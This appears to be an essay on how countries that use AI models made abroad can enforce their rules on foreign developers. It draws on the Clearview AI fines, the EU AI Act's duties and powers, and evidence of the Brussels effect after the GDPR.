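# Enforcing national AI rules on models trained abroad: lessons from reprint piracy and copyright treaties

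## What happens when a model is trained in one country and used in another

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model can do something useful, such as answer questions or write software. Few firms have the money, chips and data to train the most advanced models, and those firms are in only a few places. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, describe the United States and China as the main "developer states", with France and only a few others behind them. Nearly every other country is a "deployer state", whose businesses adapt and use models made elsewhere.

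A deployer state that wants to regulate AI therefore has to deal with makers who work under another country's law. States faced the same problem in the 18th and 19th centuries, when printers in Ireland, Belgium and the United States reprinted foreign books on a large scale without the owners' permission. The states harmed by this tried import bans and treaties. The United States later tried trade sanctions against copying in Asia. Each attempt can be judged by whether it changed what the foreign producers did and how long that took.

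### From data to user

Suppose a developer in the United States trains a language model and people in Britain use it. Britain is the home state, meaning the country whose rule is at issue, and the developer is an offshore producer, meaning one that makes its product outside the home state.

The developer first gathers data, often in very large amounts. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes datasets of billions of items, many of them text and images from the open internet. Some of that material is stored on British servers or belongs to British authors, so Britain can make rules for the publishers, website owners and dataset sellers within its borders. But copyright is territorial, which means that the law of the country where the copying happens normally governs it. British copyright law therefore doesn't normally apply to copies made on a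 machine in Virginia.

Next the developer cleans the data, breaks the text into words and parts of words, and turns these into numbers. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts missing or following words, and the computer adjusts the weights according to the errors. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, more specialised dataset to turn the raw model into, for example, an assistant. If all this happens in an American data centre, Britain cannot inspect or seize anything there. It may still have some power over the company. A developer with a London office has staff, a lease and a bank account in Britain, and will probably answer letters from a British regulator. But developers choose where to train, and the UK government observes that they often choose places where copyright law is most flexible, though other factors matter too.

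After release, the model can reach British users in several ways, most often as a remote service. A question typed in Leeds may be processed in a data centre in Oregon, in which case the weights never enter Britain. The state could punish the user, though few governments would want to. It could also order British banks and card companies to stop subscription payments, order network operators to block the service, or put conditions on an app store's British subsidiary. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location. If the developer rents servers from a cloud host with a data centre in Britain, British officials can enter that data centre.

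Other people use the model inside a product, sometimes without knowing it. For example, a British firm might build a legal research tool on a model whose developer sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm's software send requests to the model. According to the UK government, many British developers work this way, taking a base model from a country such as the United States or China and fine-tuning it for one task. The home state has the most power in these cases because the firm has directors, customers and money in the country. Hacker and colleagues point out that regulators can punish such a firm without foreign help. But a firm that uses a model through an API can only filter the answers and choose which documents the model consults. It cannot see the model's inner workings or repeat the original training. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers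 cannot deal with every risk from a general-purpose model.

The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer then does not need to run servers or bill anyone, and it cannot recall the copies. Britain can regulate the companies that use the weights in business and the British cloud hosts that larger models need. In practice, it cannot detect a person running the model on a good enough computer at home, and a penalty on the developer would not affect copies already made.

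### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, distinguishes two kinds of state authority under international law: jurisdiction to prescribe, the authority to make rules, and jurisdiction to enforce, the authority to make people comply with them. A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection with that conduct, for instance because the conduct has substantial effects on its territory. Such a rule is extraterritorial, meaning that it attaches consequences at home to something that took place elsewhere.

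Enforcement is far more restricted. The leading case is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, about a French and a Turkish ship that collided on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Lawyers dispute other parts of the judgment, but Kamminga treats this part as settled.

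States have more latitude to regulate foreign firms that enter their markets. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, cites a 2011 ruling by the EU's highest court on airlines' carbon emissions. The court held that the EU may require any company wishing to provide services on its territory to meet EU standards, and it upheld a scheme that counted miles flown outside the EU. Foreign governments still objected strongly.

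The case of Clearview AI, an American company, shows that regulators can have the power to fine a foreign firm without being able to make it pay. Clearview copies pictures of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that finds other pictures of the same person. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, the company claims to have more than 60 billion pictures. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers foreign firms that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands applied it, fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total and ordered it to delete their residents' data. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) found that the company had not paid any of the fines. The Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the papers for a €20 million fine and recorded that no representative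 came to collect them.

A state can collect a fine where the debtor has assets. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not start collecting because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. The remaining option is the American courts, but they do not collect other governments' taxes, fines and penalties. Weingarden's *Privacy across borders* calls this the revenue rule. The rule does not stop individuals from suing for compensation. IAPP's *How U.S. companies without EU assets should approach business contracts* notes that a uniform statute on foreign money judgments, which about half the US states have adopted, also excludes "a fine or other penalty".

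Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for the board of EU privacy regulators, concluded that GDPR fines would very probably be unenforceable in the United States. She found a narrow possible exception, because American judges consider whether a payment punishes or compensates, and an Arizona court once recognised a foreign order to repay the costs of an investigation. She also questioned the GDPR's scope, since it applies to firms that target people in the EU even if the effects there are not substantial. A foreign court that considers this scope excessive has another reason to refuse enforcement.

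Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022, but the case has not yet reached the collection stage. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal allowed the Commissioner's appeal in part in October 2025. The next appeal, still about whether British law covers the company, opened on 19 October 2026, almost four and a half years after the fine (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

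Local assets solve only part of the problem. Ireland's regulator polices companies such as Google, which has a large office in Dublin. The regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company owes it. Ireland still has assets it can seize once a fine is confirmed, whereas Greece has none.

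Regulators that cannot collect a fine from a foreign company look for someone else they can reach. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they risked penalties if they used Clearview, and examined whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reported that an Italian commissioner had asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help serving notice on the company. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, reasoning that managers who ignore a fine might still want to travel to Europe. Of these steps, only the Dutch warning to users was entirely within a regulator's own power.

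### Why reprinting is a useful comparison

Reprint piracy meant printing a foreign book without its owner's consent. The word "piracy" is slightly misleading, because the printer usually broke no law where he worked. Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 gave authors control over who could reproduce their books, but it did not apply to printers in Dublin or Philadelphia. The owner in London lost sales when cheap copies were sold abroad or imported into Britain. A developer that lawfully trains a model in one country and has users in another is in much the same position as the foreign printer.

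The remedies are also similar. Before copyright, European rulers granted printers exclusive privileges to print particular books. A privilege applied only to presses within the ruler's territory, so it usually came with a ban on importing foreign printings. That ban was an early market-access condition, a requirement that a product or its maker must meet before the product can be sold in a country. The old cases are also finished, so historians can date both the rule and the response to it, which is rarely possible yet for AI.

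The comparison with books has limits. Customs officers could open a crate of books, but a served model's answers cross the border separately, in seconds, among all the other traffic. This makes border control harder, but it gives the developer a control that no printer had. The developer can alter the model after release or shut out one country's users overnight, so a special version or a withdrawal costs it much less than it would have cost a publisher with a warehouse full of stock. Downloaded weights are more like books, except that anyone with a copy can use it to make more.

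The purpose of the rules often differs as well. Copyright is property, and its owner watches for copies, sues at his own expense and may settle for money. Many AI rules protect public safety, which has no owner, so the state has to watch for violations, and a later payment does not undo the harm. This difference also matters in foreign courts. American judges distinguish compensation from punishment, so an author's claim for damages has a better chance there than a foreign regulator's fine.

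Models also become outdated faster than books. A popular novel could stay worth reprinting for decades, so a treaty that took years to negotiate still had something to protect. Developers replace their leading models within months, and several generations have been released and replaced during the British proceedings against Clearview. A rule that depends on litigation about one model will often take effect after people have stopped using that model. A rule about how the developer works stays useful for longer because it also covers later models.

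### Five outcomes and a measure of speed

An offshore producer can respond to a home state's rule in five ways:

- Compliance everywhere: the producer changes its product or its practice in all its markets.
- A separate version: the producer meets the rule only in what it supplies to the home state.
- Withdrawal: the producer stops supplying the home state, or never starts.
- Evasion: the producer takes steps to get round the rule while its product still reaches the home state, for example through smugglers, middlemen or compliance on paper.
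- No change: the producer carries on as before and, if penalties come, ignores them.

Which of these outcomes counts as success depends on the rule's purpose. A separate version may fully satisfy a state that wants to protect its own consumers. A withdrawal achieves little if the state is worried about what a dangerous model could do in anyone's hands, because the model still exists and foreigners still use it.

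Speed is the time between a rule, or the first step to enforce it, and a change in the producer's behaviour. The choice of starting point matters because a state can leave a rule unused for years. A court judgment or the signing of a treaty marks the end of this period only if the producer changes its behaviour. Even then, the rule may not be the cause. A trade can also shrink when prices fall or a war closes a port, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish these causes from the rule's effect.

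Clearview appears to have withdrawn from the EU market. The company says it has no customers there, and Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach the tool only through a VPN. It is unclear whether the fines caused this withdrawal. Clearview also appears to have kept collecting Europeans' faces, despite the regulators' orders to stop. More than three years had passed since the Greek fine when noyb filed its complaint.

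There are four competing views on what a home state should do about producers like this. One is that a developer should have to meet the state's requirements before it may supply a model there, as under the EU's AI Act. Another relies on the Brussels effect, in which a large market's rules tend to spread by themselves because firms find a single version cheaper or because other states copy the law. Supporters of treaties argue that because a state can't enforce its rules beyond its border, states should agree on common standards and each apply them to the producers on its own soil. The most modest view is that a state should regulate the firms and users it can reach at home and leave the regulation of training to the country where it happens.

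Hacker and colleagues want states where models are used to police their own deployers and also to work together to set international standards, because they think only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad on their own.

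## The case for making market entry conditional

Clearview could ignore Europe's regulators because it wanted only photographs from Europe, which it could copy without anyone's permission. Most AI developers also want subscribers and business customers there. Supporters of market-access conditions argue that a state that controls who may sell to its people does not need inspectors in a Californian laboratory, because a developer that wants the sales will open its records to get them.

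Hacker and colleagues write that regulators have struggled with the big platforms because these companies have market power and know far more about their own operations than any official does. They see the local firms that adapt foreign models for hospitals or banks as more like ordinary software companies. There are too many of these firms to press jointly for soft enforcement, and those that follow the rules want the state to catch competitors that don't. They also gain when the state regulates the developers that supply them, because they get better-tested models and share the liability with those developers if something goes wrong.

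The argument depends on competition among deployers, which Hacker and colleagues advise states to protect first. But developers also sell finished products directly to the public, with no local firm in between. The EU covers these separately in its 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave the European Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems made by the same company as the model they run on (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). For such products, and for risks that arise in training, a state has to put its conditions on the foreign developer. The EU's AI Act attempts this in detail.

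### What the AI Act asks of a foreign developer

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Placing it on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. The duties therefore begin with a commercial step in Europe, much like the one the EU's highest court relied on in the airline emissions case.

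The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists the duties that the AI Act places on providers of these models. Article 53 requires them to draw up technical documentation, give certain information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can add models to this class on grounds such as their capabilities or number of users.

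Some of these duties concern work that the developer finished long before the model reached Europe. For example, a developer cannot write an accurate summary of its training data unless it kept records during training. Recital 106 of the Act goes further and suggests that training abroad should respect EU copyright rules, but this claim is more disputed.

A provider from outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that EU law already uses this device for data protection, online platforms and medical devices. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and verifies that the provider has met its duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can write to the representative instead of the developer.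 This removes the difficulty the Greek authority had in delivering its papers to Clearview. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

The representative gives the Commission a contact but no assets to seize if a fine goes unpaid, because fines fall on the provider. Developers that release a model's weights publicly under a free and open-source licence do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

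The developer decides for itself that the model meets the rules and launches it without having to wait for approval. The Commission checks afterwards.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with the GDPR, which regulators in 27 countries enforce with uneven resources. He describes the Office's powers as a series of increasingly severe steps.

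Article 91 of the EU AI Act covers the mildest step, a request for documents and information. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to the source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see what the examiners try.

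Accessing a model stored in Virginia comes close to an inspection on American soil, which the *Lotus* judgment forbids without permission. The Commission stays within the rule by ordering the developer to grant access and fining it if it refuses.

Next, under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

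The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding of infringement.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for firms with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaks a substantive duty, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure.

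If the €10 billion firm makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the largest possible fine would cost it 15% of one year's European sales. Having to withdraw the model would cost it all European sales of that model for as long as the withdrawal lasted. For a firm with substantial European business, exclusion is probably the stronger threat. Exclusion also works without help from an American court, provided that the developer obeys or the EU can block the service.

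A fine can take years. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has up to five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

Information requests can be much faster. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. But the EU first had to pass the law and wait for its transition periods to end. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) dates the original proposal to April 2021, more than five years before those requests.

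### China, South Korea and New York

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. If a foreign service does not comply, the internet regulator can arrange for network operators to block it, using a national filtering system of a kind few other states have.

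The best-known American chatbots have stayed out of China. OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to users there, and in 2024 it moved to cut off Chinese developers who were using its API. Foreign device makers that wanted to keep selling in China turned to Chinese models. Samsung used Baidu's on its phones, and Apple chose Alibaba as a partner. The filing rule can't be the whole cause of what appears to be a withdrawal, with local producers filling the gap. OpenAI had excluded China before the rule existed, and tension between the two governments gave American developers other reasons to stay away.

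South Korea requires much less. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires foreign AI companies above certain size thresholds to appoint a domestic representative if they have no office in the country. If the representative breaks the law in that role, the Act holds the company responsible. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is too small to deter a global developer, but a representative costs little compared with what the developer could lose in a dispute with the Korean government.

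New York's RAISE Act will require large developers of the most advanced models, including those based in other states, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York has no customs border or filtering system, but the US Constitution generally requires courts in one state to enforce money judgments from another, so a Californian company could not easily leave a New York penalty unpaid. New York would have much the same trouble enforcing a penalty against a Chinese developer with no American assets as Greece had with Clearview.

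### How contracts pass duties to other suppliers

A state that bans a foreign book can punish the bookseller who stocks it. The AI Act gives importers and distributors of AI systems a similar role, but Freshfields, a law firm, notes that it has no such role for general-purpose models. Much of the pressure on other firms in the supply chain comes from private contracts instead.

Suppose a company in Nairobi labels data for a German firm that sells credit-scoring software. The Kenyan company neither provides nor uses the system, so the EU AI Act may give it no duties. But the German firm will have to document its data and testing once the rules for such high-risk systems apply, from December 2027, and it cannot do so without the Kenyan company's records. The German firm therefore writes the requirements into their contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) lists the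 usual forms, including procurement questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses, duties to report incidents and promises to cover losses.

A customer can enforce such terms by taking its business elsewhere or by suing for damages, which are easier to collect abroad than a fine. Okoro and Radeljić caution that such a clause does not bring the supplier under the Act itself. They worked from documents and business scenarios in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, so their study explains how pressure reaches suppliers but does not measure how many changed their practices.

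Contracts work best when the customer has more bargaining power than the supplier. A German bank can dictate terms to a small firm in Nairobi, but a small German software company has little hope of doing so with Google. The Act also lets the software company complain to the Commission about the developer of the model it builds on. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. A firm whose product depends on one developer's API may still hesitate to sign a complaint against that developer, which weakens the prediction that deployers will help police the market.

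### The staff to check the answers

Market-access conditions generate a lot of documentation, and someone has to judge whether it is true. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36.

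In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society organisations warn that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a developer could stay in the market by writing good reports about a poorly controlled model.

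Money is part of the difficulty. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute had at its start, and found that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the institute in 2025. The Omnibus has also added to the Office's workload by making it responsible for AI built into very large online platforms. Gardhouse and colleagues add that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight, require expertise that governments struggle to obtain.

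Supporters reply that only a few companies make the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on those companies. Three dozen specialists could examine a handful of developers fairly closely, but not supervise a whole industry. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Commission told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The law also puts much of the cost of producing evidence on the developer, and the Commission can bring in outside experts.

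The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Even with the new posts, the Office would be well short of that number.

Even with more staff, using the powers would still be politically difficult. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences. An order to withdraw a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. The EU's market is large enough that exclusion would hurt developers, but their home government can threaten European exporters in return.

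### Markets too small to bargain

A more basic problem for a small country is that a developer may prefer to leave. Suppose the firm with €10 billion in annual sales makes 0.2% of them, or €20 million, in one such country. At a 20% profit margin, it earns €4 million a year there. If complying with local rules costs €5 million a year, the firm would save money by withdrawing, and the country's businesses would lose the model. The same €5 million would hardly matter in the EU, where the firm would earn €400 million in profit on a fifth of its sales.

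One answer is to keep the condition easy to meet, as South Korea has done with its requirement to appoint a local representative. A small state could also ask for the documents a developer has already written for the EU. Christoph expects regulators elsewhere to build on the EU's results if enforcement produces useful safety information. However, a state that relies on the EU's documents also accepts the EU's priorities and has to trust its checks.

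Hacker and colleagues prefer joint action. They suggest that states could gain bargaining power as large buyers of AI systems, but are unsure whether the investment would be worthwhile. They put more weight on technical standards, because the bodies that write them usually give each country's national organisation one vote, whatever the size of its market. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a developer that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Small states that help write such a standard could therefore influence what developers do to enter the EU. Hacker and colleagues see the Act as an example of deployer states acting together, but admit that others will find it hard to form a coalition as strong as the EU.

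## The case for relying on the Brussels effect

A country too small to bargain with a developer may be able to rely on the EU's rules instead. If a developer changes its model to meet those rules and then sells the same version everywhere, people in Kenya and New Zealand get the changed model even if their own governments have done nothing. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book.

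The idea of a Brussels effect grew out of the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in 1995. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* retells its history. In 1970 Congress let California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country. Twenty years later Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further again. By 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt the newer Californian rules.

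In de jure spread, other governments copy a rule into their own law. In de facto spread, firms apply the rule in places where it does not bind them. For example, California requires a warning on products that contain chemicals known to cause cancer. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to label every box than to work out which boxes will end up in California, so shoppers in other states see the warning too. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because a firm that already follows the strict rule has a reason to lobby other governments to impose it on local competitors.

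### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that EU rules spread de facto only when the EU has a large market, the capacity to regulate it and strict standards, when the targets of regulation cannot move away, and when making separate versions of a product is costly. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the draft AI Act two years before it became law.

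A firm will accept stricter rules to keep a large market than a small one. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and two of their estimates were 20% and 22%. They add that the Brussels effect also requires firms to sell across borders. EU rules on chemicals spread through a global industry, but its rules on metals did not, because most metal firms sold only in their own region. The leading AI developers sell worldwide, but many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk are local. Governments buy the systems for border control and policing, and few companies offer credit checks in more than one country.

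Regulatory capacity is the ability to write workable rules and to catch and punish firms that break them. Without it, firms can ignore the rules even inside the EU, and so have no compliant product to sell elsewhere. The EU may not have enough of this capacity for general-purpose models, since the AI Office has only a few dozen specialists to check what developers tell it.

The EU's standards must also be stricter than other countries' on at least one point, or firms would have nothing to change. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States but were less sure about China, which had already regulated recommendation algorithms. Countries' rules must also be compatible, because no single version can satisfy two contradictory laws.

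The fourth condition is that people can't easily escape a rule by moving whatever it regulates. An investment fund can buy a financial product outside the EU if European rules make it expensive, but consumers won't emigrate to avoid higher prices. AI developers can train their models almost anywhere, but they can't move their European customers. This favours the AI Act's approach of regulating models when they enter the EU market.

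Even if these four conditions hold, a firm may still make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. The last condition is therefore that making two versions must cost more than selling the strict version everywhere.

### When a firm complies, splits or leaves

Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 in the EU, and complying with a new rule there costs 10. If the developer also applies the rule elsewhere, it loses 30 there, because some customers who preferred the old product leave and the rest cost more to serve. Keeping a separate version for the EU costs 15. The first row of the table shows what the developer has left under each choice. The other rows change one number at a time.

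| Case | Comply everywhere | Separate EU version | Leave the EU | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate version costs 15 | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 | 100 − 10 − 15 = 75 | 0 | Split |
| Separate version costs 40 | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 | 100 − 10 − 40 = 50 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| Compliance costs 90, separate version 15 | 100 − 90 − 30 = −20 | 100 − 90 − 15 = −5 | 0 | Leave |

The developer complies everywhere only when a separate version costs more than the 30 it would lose abroad. The cost of complying in the EU doesn't affect this choice, because the developer pays it either way. A more expensive rule is therefore no more likely to spread unless it also makes separate versions harder to maintain. It may instead drive the developer out of the EU, and some AI companies have already delayed or withheld products in Europe.

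The loss abroad varies from rule to rule. Siegmann and Anderljung note that it can become a gain if customers elsewhere see EU compliance as a sign of quality. Firms that sell different versions in different markets also risk criticism for double standards, which Nestlé faced when it sold more hazardous products in developing countries than in Europe. But some rules cost more with every customer. A report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite estimated that 15,000 to 35,000 people moderate content for Facebook, and a company needs more moderators as its user base grows. If a rule requires people to supervise an AI system, applying it worldwide could be expensive even for a developer that already complies in Europe.

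### Why training rules are harder to split than output rules

The cost of a separate version depends largely on how early in production the two versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early divergence "early forking". If the EU bans a certain kind of data from training, a developer that wants to keep using the data elsewhere has to train a second model without it, then test, update and run both. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, and note that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had been doubling about every six months. Training a leading model now costs far more, so a second one is a serious expense.

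A developer can limit its compliance to one place more cheaply when a rule covers a model's outputs. If the EU requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, the developer can look up each user's approximate location and show the notice only to users in Europe. A filter that blocks certain answers can also be applied only to those users. Tesla similarly used a software update to remove some driver-assistance functions only from cars in Europe. Fine-tuning a separate European version of a model costs more than adding a notice but much less than training a new model.

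Josephson estimates a roughly 80% chance that safety requirements would spread beyond California if the state applied them to any model trained on Californians' personal data. Developers cannot realistically work out which items in a huge dataset came from Californians, so nearly every model would be covered. He puts the chance at only about 20% for requirements triggered by the amount of computation used in training, partly because he sees little political will for such a rule, and partly because a developer could save a copy of the model before training passes the limit and sell that copy in California. The expense of making a separate version to comply with a training rule therefore depends on whether the developer gets that version as a by-product of making the other one.

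Training rules can also make developers less likely to apply EU rules worldwide. If the EU required developers to train on European data, and India and Brazil required local data too, developers would need several versions of their models anyway. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the Brussels effect to be weaker for Chinese firms, because most of the largest sold only in China and the others already had separate products for foreign markets.

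The draft AI Act that Siegmann and Anderljung studied had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They thought the rules were likely to spread abroad for some of these models, depending on whether the final law covered them and required changes early in production. The final Act does cover them, but most of its duties concern documentation, testing and reporting rather than how developers train them. Some of this work still benefits other countries. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before launching it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, and anyone can read a published summary of its training data. But Brazilians get a safer model only if the developer responds to the tests by fixing the model itself, not just the European service.

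### What firms did after the GDPR

Data privacy is the best-measured test of the theory. The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, generally did not cover American websites' dealings with Americans. But Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere that spring, and supporters of the theory took this as confirmation.

Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* examined whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, usually every week, from November 2017 to October 2019. More than half were popular sites run from outside the EU, most of them American, and he used the versions shown to American visitors. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, these sites on average added almost 20% new text to their policies.

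Much of the new text did not benefit Americans. Frankenreiter had 150 of the policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have personal data deleted. By October 2018, 52 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for Americans. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved several of the rights for Europeans.

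Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Filling the Void*. They compared privacy policies from before and after the GDPR and found that 75% of firms used the same policy on their American and European sites. The sample had 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. Many of the firms had revised their American policies in line with the GDPR, for instance by promising to tell users about security breaches.

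The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 sites did not favour Europeans, but at least 82 of those gave everyone weak protection, meeting no more than half of the requirements for anyone. A policy with the same text for everyone can also give different users different rights, as Pinterest's did. The 75% figure therefore overstates how many firms gave Americans the full European protections, though it is good evidence that many wrote only one policy.

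Changes to how websites worked appear to have spread further than legal rights. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*. They found that sites reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect, including sites that had non-European audiences and were not covered by the law. Frankenreiter calls this perhaps the strongest evidence for the Brussels effect, and accepts that his own method could have missed such changes. The result fits the argument about early forking, because a company may have to build a second website to keep a design change in Europe, while it can limit a legal right to Europeans with one sentence.

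Some publishers, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, instead blocked European visitors when the GDPR took effect. The papers' American readers gained nothing from the law, and Europeans lost access.

### Why some firms extended the rules

Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the cost of running a second system were the main reason for complying everywhere, because a large company can spread that cost over more users. A site's share of European visitors made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to offer equal rights, probably because their customers care a great deal about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may also have wanted to persuade American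 politicians that a new privacy law was unnecessary.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis give more weight to cost, finding that firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide. But the strongest predictor was a physical presence in the EU, which they think may reflect the influence of European staff and in-house lawyers on their American colleagues. They found no evidence that firms extended their policies out of fear of EU penalties.

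On this evidence, the largest AI developers look like good candidates to extend EU rules to users outside the EU, because of their size, because many have European offices, and because they worry about regulation at home. But a company that extends a rule for the sake of its reputation can change its mind, and a country that relied on the company's promise then has no law to enforce. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let users have their personal information erased, but by January 2019 the company offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

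The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but Frankenreiter found that few if any American sites met many of its requirements by April 2018. Most of the change in privacy policies came in the weeks around the date the law took effect, roughly two years after its adoption.

### When governments copy the rules

De jure spread, in which other countries adopt EU rules into their own law, avoids the problem of broken promises because it gives a country a law of its own. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen. Governments may copy a rule because they think it is good, or adopt it after the EU promotes it in international bodies. Multinational firms may lobby for it so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU can also offer trade or other benefits to countries that adopt it. They found that the lobbying route had been demonstrated for only one EU law, on environmental management.

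By 2022 six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted rules similar to the GDPR. China's 2021 privacy law gave people similar protection against companies, though not against the state. But copying a law doesn't guarantee that it will have much effect. More than a dozen countries modeled laws on the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which had produced little litigation even in Europe.

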